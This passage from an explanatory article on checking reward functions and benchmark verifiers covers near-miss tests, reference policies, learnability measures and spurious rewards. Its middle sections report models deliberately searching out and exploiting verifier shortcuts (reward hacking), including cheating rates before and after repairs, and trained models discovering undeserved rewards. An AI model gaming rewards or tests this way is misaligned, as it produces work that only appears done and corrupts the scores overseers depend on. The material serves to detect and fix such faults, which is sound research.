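They ran all five on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and only the first, second and fourth on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. They also audited three other benchmarks, partly by having a language model read each verifier's code and write candidates against it. To test that model, they gave it one verifier written to be correct and one with a planted defect, and it flagged only the planted defect.

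| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Faults confirmed by running a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 reject an empty run but accept a near-miss; 24 more pass an empty run on the database comparison |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to an incomplete patch |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong candidate or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
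| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

The value of near-misses is clearest on the 33 tasks in τ²-bench, where the reference solution passed and the empty run failed, so the two routine controls would have revealed no fault. Yet the verifiers rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped a required step or got one value slightly wrong would have passed about half the time. On the other 24 tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, as in tau-bench, so an empty run would have been enough to find the fault. On 23 of them, the verifier checks only the database and gives the empty run full marks. None of the 146 verifiers rejected an equivalent.

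DeepSWE is a benchmark of long programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered its hand-written verifiers the strongest they examined, but 34% of them still gave full marks to a patch with a missing hunk (a block of neighbouring changed lines). Removing single lines instead raised the count to 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. The researchers reported the lower figure because a patch missing only a comment still works, so it isn't a near-miss.

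The Terminal-Bench results show why the fourth gate matters. The verifiers accepted 44 of the 133 shortened or corrupted candidates. On inspection, 34 of the 44 met every requirement of the task, many because the removed line had only printed a message or run a check. Without a person to examine them, the researchers would have reported 44 faulty verdicts instead of 10.

Half of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks never reached that stage. The reference solution failed on 22 and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. The researchers blamed their own setup and excluded these 33 tasks without counting them as defects. The six faulty tasks are therefore 18% of the 33 that remained. The corruptions were made without looking at what each verifier checked, so more specific ones might have exposed more faults.

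MCP-Atlas tests how agents use tools, and a single language model judges every task. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, so Zhang and colleagues tried answers just inside and just outside that limit. The judge rejected answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted answers that were 6% off on 40. A number far outside the limit would not have shown how imprecisely the judge applied it.

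Near-misses don't always reveal a fault. Zhang and colleagues created them for SWE-bench Verified by deleting one added line from the correct patch wherever they could. On 138 of 140 tasks, the verifier rejected every such patch and every empty one. It gave inconsistent verdicts on the other two. The researchers still regard passing the gates as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a verdict, because they tested only the candidates they had built.

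### Agents that search for shortcuts

A person who writes near-misses can test only the mistakes they think of. A capable agent can instead be told to look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told the models to look for shortcuts but did not show them the verifiers' code. A language model then read the successful runs and separated the shortcuts from legitimate solutions.

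The models found shortcuts in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found them in 47 of 89 tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and agreed with the judge every time. An agent that isn't trying to cheat may never find these shortcuts, so the figures don't show how often they would distort ordinary scores. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so a shortcut that a model can find when asked is a serious concern in training.

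A failed search for flaws is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the result depends on what the searching agent knows. Zeng and colleagues repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks over up to 15 rounds, using the same model to alternately attack and fix each verifier. The repairs reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating from 70% to 12%. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its success rate fell only from 99% to 63%. A designer who had tested the tasks only without giving the model the code might have thought them nearly secure.

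The repairs also needed checking. Zeng and colleagues replayed known honest solutions against each new verifier, had a fresh agent try to solve the task honestly, and reviewed the changes. With these safeguards, Opus 5 solved the repaired tasks honestly in 91% of attempts. Without them, it did so in 71%, because some repairs had blocked legitimate solutions.

Developers now use adversarial agents to choose training tasks. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes how the company selected tasks for Beam, an open-weight model for coding and other agent work. For each command-line task, the reference solution had to earn 1.0 in all five attempts, and an empty run had to earn 0.0 in all five. The tasks then went through quality checks and trial runs. An adversarial agent with a catalogue of known kinds of reward hacking tried to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete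 solution. Reflection AI discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

For programming tasks, the company used a method closer to near-misses. An agent first listed the task's requirements, before it could see the hidden tests or the reference solution. It then matched each requirement to a check and tried to write incomplete programs that would pass because of gaps in the checks. Like writing the expected order first, listing the requirements first matters because an agent that had already seen the tests might have listed only what they checked.

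Reflection AI's filters together reduced several million candidate tasks to nearly one million. During training, the model still found new ways to earn undeserved rewards, so the company had to update the instructions of the judge that checked for them and remove more tasks.

### Coverage matters more than quality

A reference policy can expose a fault only if it does something that the reward scores wrongly. Suppose the reward is wrong by some amount for certain events, such as passing the gate. The resulting error in a policy's expected return is

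error in J(π) = Σ (expected number of times π causes the event) × (error in the reward for that event)

If none of the reference policies causes the event, the fault changes none of their returns, and running them for longer won't reveal it. If they all cause it equally often, the fault moves all their returns by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The set therefore needs policies that cause each event at very different rates. The table gives the average daily counts for the courier.

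| Policy | Deliveries | Minutes of driving | Crashes | Gate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-like | 1 | 2.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Conservative | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Greedy | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Circling | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The first five policies pass the gate at most once a day, so the bonus hardly separates them. Adding another skilled driver wouldn't test the bonus any further, because it would also pass the gate once. The circling courier exposes the fault at once, even though it is useless at the job. A designer can look for columns in the table with a narrow range of values and write a policy that goes far outside that range. The table won't help find events that nobody thought to count, such as a parcel left in the rain.

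In the experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, which supports the idea that a reference policy need not be good. The experiments covered four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, directing self-driving cars on a motorway and watering tomatoes in a small grid. Each started with a faulty reward. In the motorway task, the reward was the average speed of the traffic, and the trained cars learned to block a slip road to keep other vehicles from joining. A simulated judge then used the true reward to compare runs of the trained policy with runs of the reference policy.

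However, the trained policy had already exposed the fault by exploiting it, so the random reference policy only had to behave differently enough for the judge to see a contrast. Before training, there is no such policy to compare with, and a random one may never trigger the fault. The random courier, for example, couldn't circle the depot because that wasn't among the three options it chose from each day.

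## Why a correct order does not show that a learner can improve

A reward function with no exploitable fault can still be useless for training, because a learner may never come across the behaviour it rewards. Before a training run, a designer is counting on three separate claims:

1. The reward ranks known policies correctly.
2. The reward gives this particular learner a signal it can use.
3. A learner that follows the signal ends up with the behaviour the designer wants.

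Reference policies test only whether the reward function ranks policies in the right order. The good ones come from someone who already knows how to do the task, so their scores don't show whether a learner without that knowledge could work out how to do it.

### The courier with 12 junctions

In a harder version of the courier example, the repaired reward still has its crash penalty of 100, but the long road now has 12 junctions. Each junction has three exits, only one of which is right. The trip takes 6 minutes whichever exits the courier chooses, but it ends in a delivery only if all 12 choices are right.

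The oracle-like and conservative scripts have the correct route coded in, so they still earn 7.2 and 4. The idle courier still earns 0 and the greedy one still earns −13.8. The random courier now picks its exits at random whenever it takes the long road, so its average falls from −3.27 to −6.6. All ten pairs are still in the expected order.

A learner starts without knowing the way. If it picks exits at random, it delivers on average once in 3¹² (531,441) long-road trips, so it has a 1.9% chance of making any delivery in 10,000 trips. Each failed trip loses 6 points, the short road loses an average of 13.8 points a day, and parking loses none. A learner that relies on its own experience therefore tends towards parking. A large crash penalty can also cause inaction early in training, but here the points lost by driving are enough to make the learner avoid the long road.

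The ranking is correct, because until the courier knows the way, parking is better than driving around for 6 minutes with an undelivered parcel.

The designer could add a bonus of 0.5 points for each right exit, so that the learner has something to follow. This would make the task easier to learn, but it would also create an inversion, because the conservative courier would then earn 4 + 6 = 10 points a day, while the oracle-like one, which takes the long road only on icy days, would average 8.4.

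A safer remedy is to keep the reward and change where training episodes start. If the courier starts at the last junction, it finds the right exit after three tries on average. The designer can then move the start back one junction at a time. A learner that remembers what it has found needs about 36 trips to learn the whole route. Whether a learner can improve depends on the starting point, the learning method and the number of attempts as well as the reward.

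A standard test problem has the same difficulty. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, the agent chooses how hard to push the car at each step. According to Gymnasium's documentation page *Mountain Car Continuous*, reaching the top earns 100 points, each step costs 0.1 times the square of the push, and an episode lasts at most 999 steps. A motionless car scores 0. A car that pushes at random, uniformly between full reverse and full forward, scores about -33 if it never reaches the top. A car that reaches the top after 100 steps at full power scores 90. The reward ranks these three policies correctly, but *GEP-PG* (2018) calls it deceptive until the agent has reached the goal, because it may drive the learning in the wrong direction. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an older description of the task, says that an agent that doesn't succeed soon enough will learn that "it is better not to move".

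### When every attempt gets the same score

Language models usually start with some ability, so they rarely explore as blindly as the courier. But a common method of training them can also leave them without a signal. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

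A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one attempt out of eight passes and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

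If the model passes with probability p and each group has G attempts, the probability of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

A passing reference solution shows that a task can be solved, whereas p is how often the model about to be trained solves it. The designer should check both, and should measure p separately for each task because an average can hide a lack of signal. A model that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has an average success rate of 50%, yet none of its groups gives any signal.

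Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, sample several answers to each problem from the untrained model and keep only the problems that get both right and wrong answers. The number of samples matters, because a model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all eight of eight attempts 92% of the time. A designer who drops every problem with no success in eight attempts will lose many that would be usable with more samples per problem.

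Their results also suggest why the starting success rate matters so much. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found that training had changed the preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions. The new choice was almost always among the original model's five most likely tokens. In these cases, training mostly made the model choose more reliably among behaviors it already had.

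Partial credit makes ties rarer, but the resulting signal may reflect a trivial difference. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and seven score 0.30 while one scores 0.31 for a tidier log. The formula divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the attempt with the tidier log gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a correct answer gets among seven wrong ones.

### What random behaviour can show

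John Schulman advises checking whether random behaviour occasionally does the right thing, which is a rough test of learnability. Several researchers have tried to make this test more precise.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested untrained neural networks with random weights. They used three small network designs, drew 10,000 networks of each design, and ran every network for 20 episodes on five classic control tasks. Unlike a policy that picks a random action at every step, a network with random weights responds to the same situation in the same way each time, so it can carry out a consistent plan by luck.

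In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, over 3% of the simplest networks solved the task. At that rate, guessing weights at random would take about 33 tries on average, and Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is too trivial for testing sophisticated algorithms. In the standard Mountain Car, most networks got the minimum score, so a learner that improves by small steps has no differences in score to learn from. In the continuous version, none of the 10,000 simplest networks averaged above zero, but the best network with two hidden layers averaged 96.

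The distribution of scores is more useful than their average. If it rises smoothly from bad to good, a learner can probably improve gradually, whereas a long flat stretch suggests it will need to explore more actively. But the distribution depends on the networks used. When the researchers gave each neuron an extra constant input, fewer than one in 1,000 networks scored above the minimum in Mountain Car. They left open how well such distributions predict the success of real learning algorithms.

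Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, took up that question. Their measure is the mutual information between a policy's parameters Θ and its return R:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[ H(R | Θ) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when returns vary widely across all policies, and the second is small when each policy gets nearly the same return every time. A high value therefore means the choice of policy largely determines the return.

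The measure varies widely in the courier example. In the original environment, the courier's returns reveal whether it always parks, always takes the short road or always takes the long road. If the three are equally likely, the information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On the road with 12 junctions, all but one of the 531,441 fixed sequences of exits earn −6. Across all the sequences, the information is only about 0.00004 bits.

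Reversing the sign of every reward would leave this measure unchanged, although the worst policy would become the best. Furuta and colleagues therefore also tried a version that favours high returns. It replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", whose probability is

exp((r − r_max) / η)

where r_max is the highest return and η controls how quickly the probability falls below it. For each of 12 control tasks, they drew 1,000 sets of weights for each of 56 kinds of network and ran every one for 1,000 episodes. They then compared the measures with the average performance of many learning algorithms. The version that favours high returns had a correlation of 0.81 with that performance, while the variance of the returns had one of only 0.37.

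Furuta and colleagues also applied both measures to 16 reward functions for reaching a goal, before any training on them. The measures correlated positively with how well PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, later did on each reward. But their main experiment took 56 million episodes per task, far more than a short training run. That much sampling is easier to justify when the designer has many rewards to compare, because the random policies don't depend on the reward and their recorded runs can be scored again under each one. The measures describe only the start of training, and learning may get harder later. Furuta and colleagues add that the measures show how easily a learner can optimize a reward, and that designers should choose one that also reflects true success.

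### Acting greedily on a random policy's values

Besides showing whether success is possible, a random policy can be used to estimate the value of each action. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, considered an agent that takes one available action and then acts at random until the end of the episode. The average return after each action is that action's value under the random policy. An agent can then act greedily by always taking the action with the highest value.

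The researchers computed the values exactly for 155 environments without chance events, drawn from Atari games, levels of the Procgen games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal. They also trained PPO on each environment for 5 million steps:

| Is acting greedily on the random values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
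| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it.

The road with 12 junctions has the property, yet it is very hard to learn. After the right first exit, a random courier has a 1 in 177,147 chance of delivering, and after a wrong one it has none. The right exit therefore has the higher value, but a learner would need over 100,000 random trips to have a good chance of noticing this.

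Laidlaw and colleagues account for this with a measure they call the effective horizon. They imagine an agent that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. It then repeats the procedure at the next step. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A m

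for the cheapest k and m that find an optimal policy at least half the time. The total number of steps needed grows as A^H. For the road with 12 junctions, H is close to 12, so looking at random trips is hardly better than trying every route.

Their examples also distinguish a late reward from one that gives no credit for partial success. If every right action earns a point, H is small, and it stays small when the agent gets all its points together at the end, so a late reward is not necessarily a problem. The courier's task is hard because a route with 11 right exits earns no more than one with none.

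The number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, and predictions of whether PPO would succeed were 86% accurate. Computing H exactly requires a complete table of the environment, which few designers have. H also doesn't account for generalization, the ability to apply what works in one situation to similar ones. The original 2023 study left out chance events, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to them.

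A designer can still use the method on a small scale. If there are only a few possible first actions, the designer can force each in turn, finish the episode at random a few hundred times, and see whether the averages clearly differ. For a language model, the untrained model should replace the random policy. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly used pre-trained policies in 82 environments, where H also predicted how much the pre-training would help.

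He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that acting greedily on a random policy's values is always optimal in one class of tasks. These tasks have a limited length, no chance events, and a pass-or-fail reward only at the end. Their situations form a tree, so different choices never lead to the same situation. Solving a mathematics problem by writing one token after another meets these conditions.

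The proof uses the fact that the value of a choice in such a task is the probability that continuing at random leads to a correct answer. This value is above zero only if a correct answer is still reachable, so an agent that always takes the highest-value choice never enters a dead end when another choice can still lead to a correct answer.

The result can fail when its conditions don't hold. With partial credit, suppose one choice leads to two answers worth 0.6 each, and another leads to one answer worth 1 and one worth 0. Picking answers at random averages 0.6 after the first choice and 0.5 after the second, so the greedy agent makes the first choice and misses the perfect answer. The greedy agent can also choose wrongly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one choice succeeds half the time whatever the agent does next, and another leads to three doors, one of which always succeeds while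 the other two always fail. The first choice has the higher random value, 1/2 against 1/3, but an agent that learned the right door would do better with the second.

Even when the theorem applies, the exact values may be impossible to measure, because random tokens almost never form a correct proof, just as random exits almost never reach the customer. He et al. therefore estimate the values with the language model's own parameters, to draw on what it already knows. Their method beat existing ones by 8.2 percentage points on competition problems. They also report that it found reasoning strategies absent from the original model, which suggests that training can sometimes do more than select among existing strategies.

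### A short training run

The most direct test of whether a learner can improve is to train one briefly. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex, proposes this for OpenEnv, whose public hub now holds over 4,000 environments. It defines an environment as learnable if a model can steadily improve on it within hundreds of training steps. The hub would periodically train a known model for about 500 steps and check that this "produces signal". The proposal doesn't specify how large the improvement must be.

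This kind of test gives a clear result in some environments. In *oss agentic rl reproduction*, an attempt to repeat published training results, a model's success rate on unseen command-line tasks rose from about 15.5% before training to 23.5% after 50 steps and 51% after 550. The rate dipped at steps 300 and 500, so it is safer to look at several checkpoints than only at the last one.

*SQLEnv* describes an OpenEnv environment tested with both reference policies and a training run. An agent must answer a question about an unfamiliar database within 15 steps. It initially sees only the table names, so it has to inspect the tables and run queries before answering. It earns small rewards for useful exploration and 1 point for a correct answer. A random policy and an oracle that runs the stored correct query provide the low and high reference scores. The developer then trained a small language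 model (0.6 billion parameters) for 902 training steps.

| Policy | Correct answers | Average reward | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1.168 | 3.5 |
| Trained model | 28–30% | 0.36–0.39 | 3.5–4.0 |
| Random | 0% | 0.247 | 15.0 |
| Untrained model, no examples | 0% | 0.01–0.02 | 10.8–12.4 |

The improvement from 0% to about 30% is much larger than the noise, though each figure comes from only 50 questions, most of them easy. Training for twice as long brought no clear gain.

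The untrained model scored well below the random policy because it usually failed to write a valid command, so the random policy's score is a poor guide to where this learner started. That score also reveals a weakness in the reward. A correct answer typically brings a total of about 1.15 points, so an agent that answered 20% of questions correctly and earned nothing on the rest would average 0.23. The random policy earns more than that without answering any. Although the oracle correctly scores above the random policy, a learner partway through training might have scored higher by continuing to explore and never answering. An earlier version of the reward did lead agents to explore endlessly.

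When a short run fails, the reward may not be the cause. *Blog Material*, by hjerpe, logs nine training runs, of which the sixth was the first clear success. The first run stalled because the reward had no penalty for carrying on after the episode ended. The next three ran into corrupted tool arguments, drifting command formats and a lack of memory. In the fifth, the model did nothing but inspect tables. It had practised beforehand on single actions, about half of which inspected a table, and a penalty then kept it close to that behaviour. Every attempt in a group was identical, so all the advantages were zero. For the sixth run, hjerpe replaced the practice data with 120 complete solutions, and the reward began to climb.

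The random and oracle policies could not have revealed most of these problems, since neither of them writes text or needs practice data.

### Improvement under a random reward

A successful training run doesn't prove that the reward is right. If the only evidence is a rising reward, the learner may have found a loop like the courier's laps around the depot. Even a rising score on a separate test can mislead, because some models improve when the reward contains no information about their answers.

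*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the best-known case, which comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while training it with correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. A designer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the reward was working well. The comparison suggests that rewarding correct answers accounted for only about 8 of the 29 points.

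The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, also improved little or got worse under random rewards.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, may have strengthened the model's existing habit of working through problems in the style of computer code. Another possible explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training leads the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

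Others argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some stronger models outside the Qwen family improve too. The starting score is also uncertain, because the format of the prompt can substantially change Qwen-Math's score before any training (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025). *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

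Memorized test problems can't easily explain the results of a later experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 on prompts made of random tokens, with rewards set by coin tosses. When each prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. The result was very different with the random tokens alone. According to the paper, the instruction prompts useful behaviour that the model is already capable of, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

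The run proposed for OpenEnv is also 500 steps long, so an environment with a completely random reward could pass that test if the model is one that responds in this way.

As a control, the designer should repeat the short training run with the rewards shuffled among the attempts in each group. Shuffling keeps the number of passes and failures the same and removes only the connection between an attempt and its reward. If the model improves as much as before, the original run is no evidence that the reward was useful. The designer should also try a second family of models and test both families on problems written after the models were trained, because a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

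### Should a reward be judged by its ranking or by what it trains?

Some researchers judge a reward function by the policies that learners develop under it, and others by how it ranks a set of runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose ranking, measured with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, partly because finding the best policy for each reward would have been infeasible. Their tasks include controlling insulin doses over 5,760 steps. They also argue that a ranking covers both good and bad runs, whereas a trained policy shows only what the reward places near the top. They aimed to produce rewards that match what people want, which they distinguish from rewards that are good for training.

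Ranking can show that a reward is bad before anyone trains a policy on it. In the insulin task, a language model wrote reward code from a detailed description of the true reward. For one version of the task, the resulting rewards had an average coefficient of only 0.21.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, add that a trained policy's poor performance does not show whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault, as Knox and colleagues had also argued. Testing such a policy in the real world may also be dangerous, for instance in driving or health care. Wulfe and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, measuring how closely the functions' values agree after removing the effect of potential-based shaping.

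However, they support their method partly by showing that it predicts how well trained policies will perform. If a comparison of rewards is useful because it predicts this, the behaviour of trained policies is still the final test. A ranking also depends on which runs it includes. The 500 runs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. A learner trained on a faulty reward might do things that appear in none of those runs.

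The better test depends on what the reward is for. Booth and colleagues found that one learner's success with a reward is weak evidence that another will succeed, so how the reward ranks policies matters more when it will define a task for many learners. For a single training run, the designer should judge the resulting policy by outcomes such as deliveries and crashes.

The two tests can also give different results. If the ranking is right but training fails, as on the road with 12 junctions, the designer should first change the starting point, the learner or the number of attempts, because changing the reward may break a correct order. Training can seem to succeed when the ranking is wrong, but the success may not last. For example, a courier trained with the depot-gate bonus might deliver parcels for weeks before it tries a second lap.
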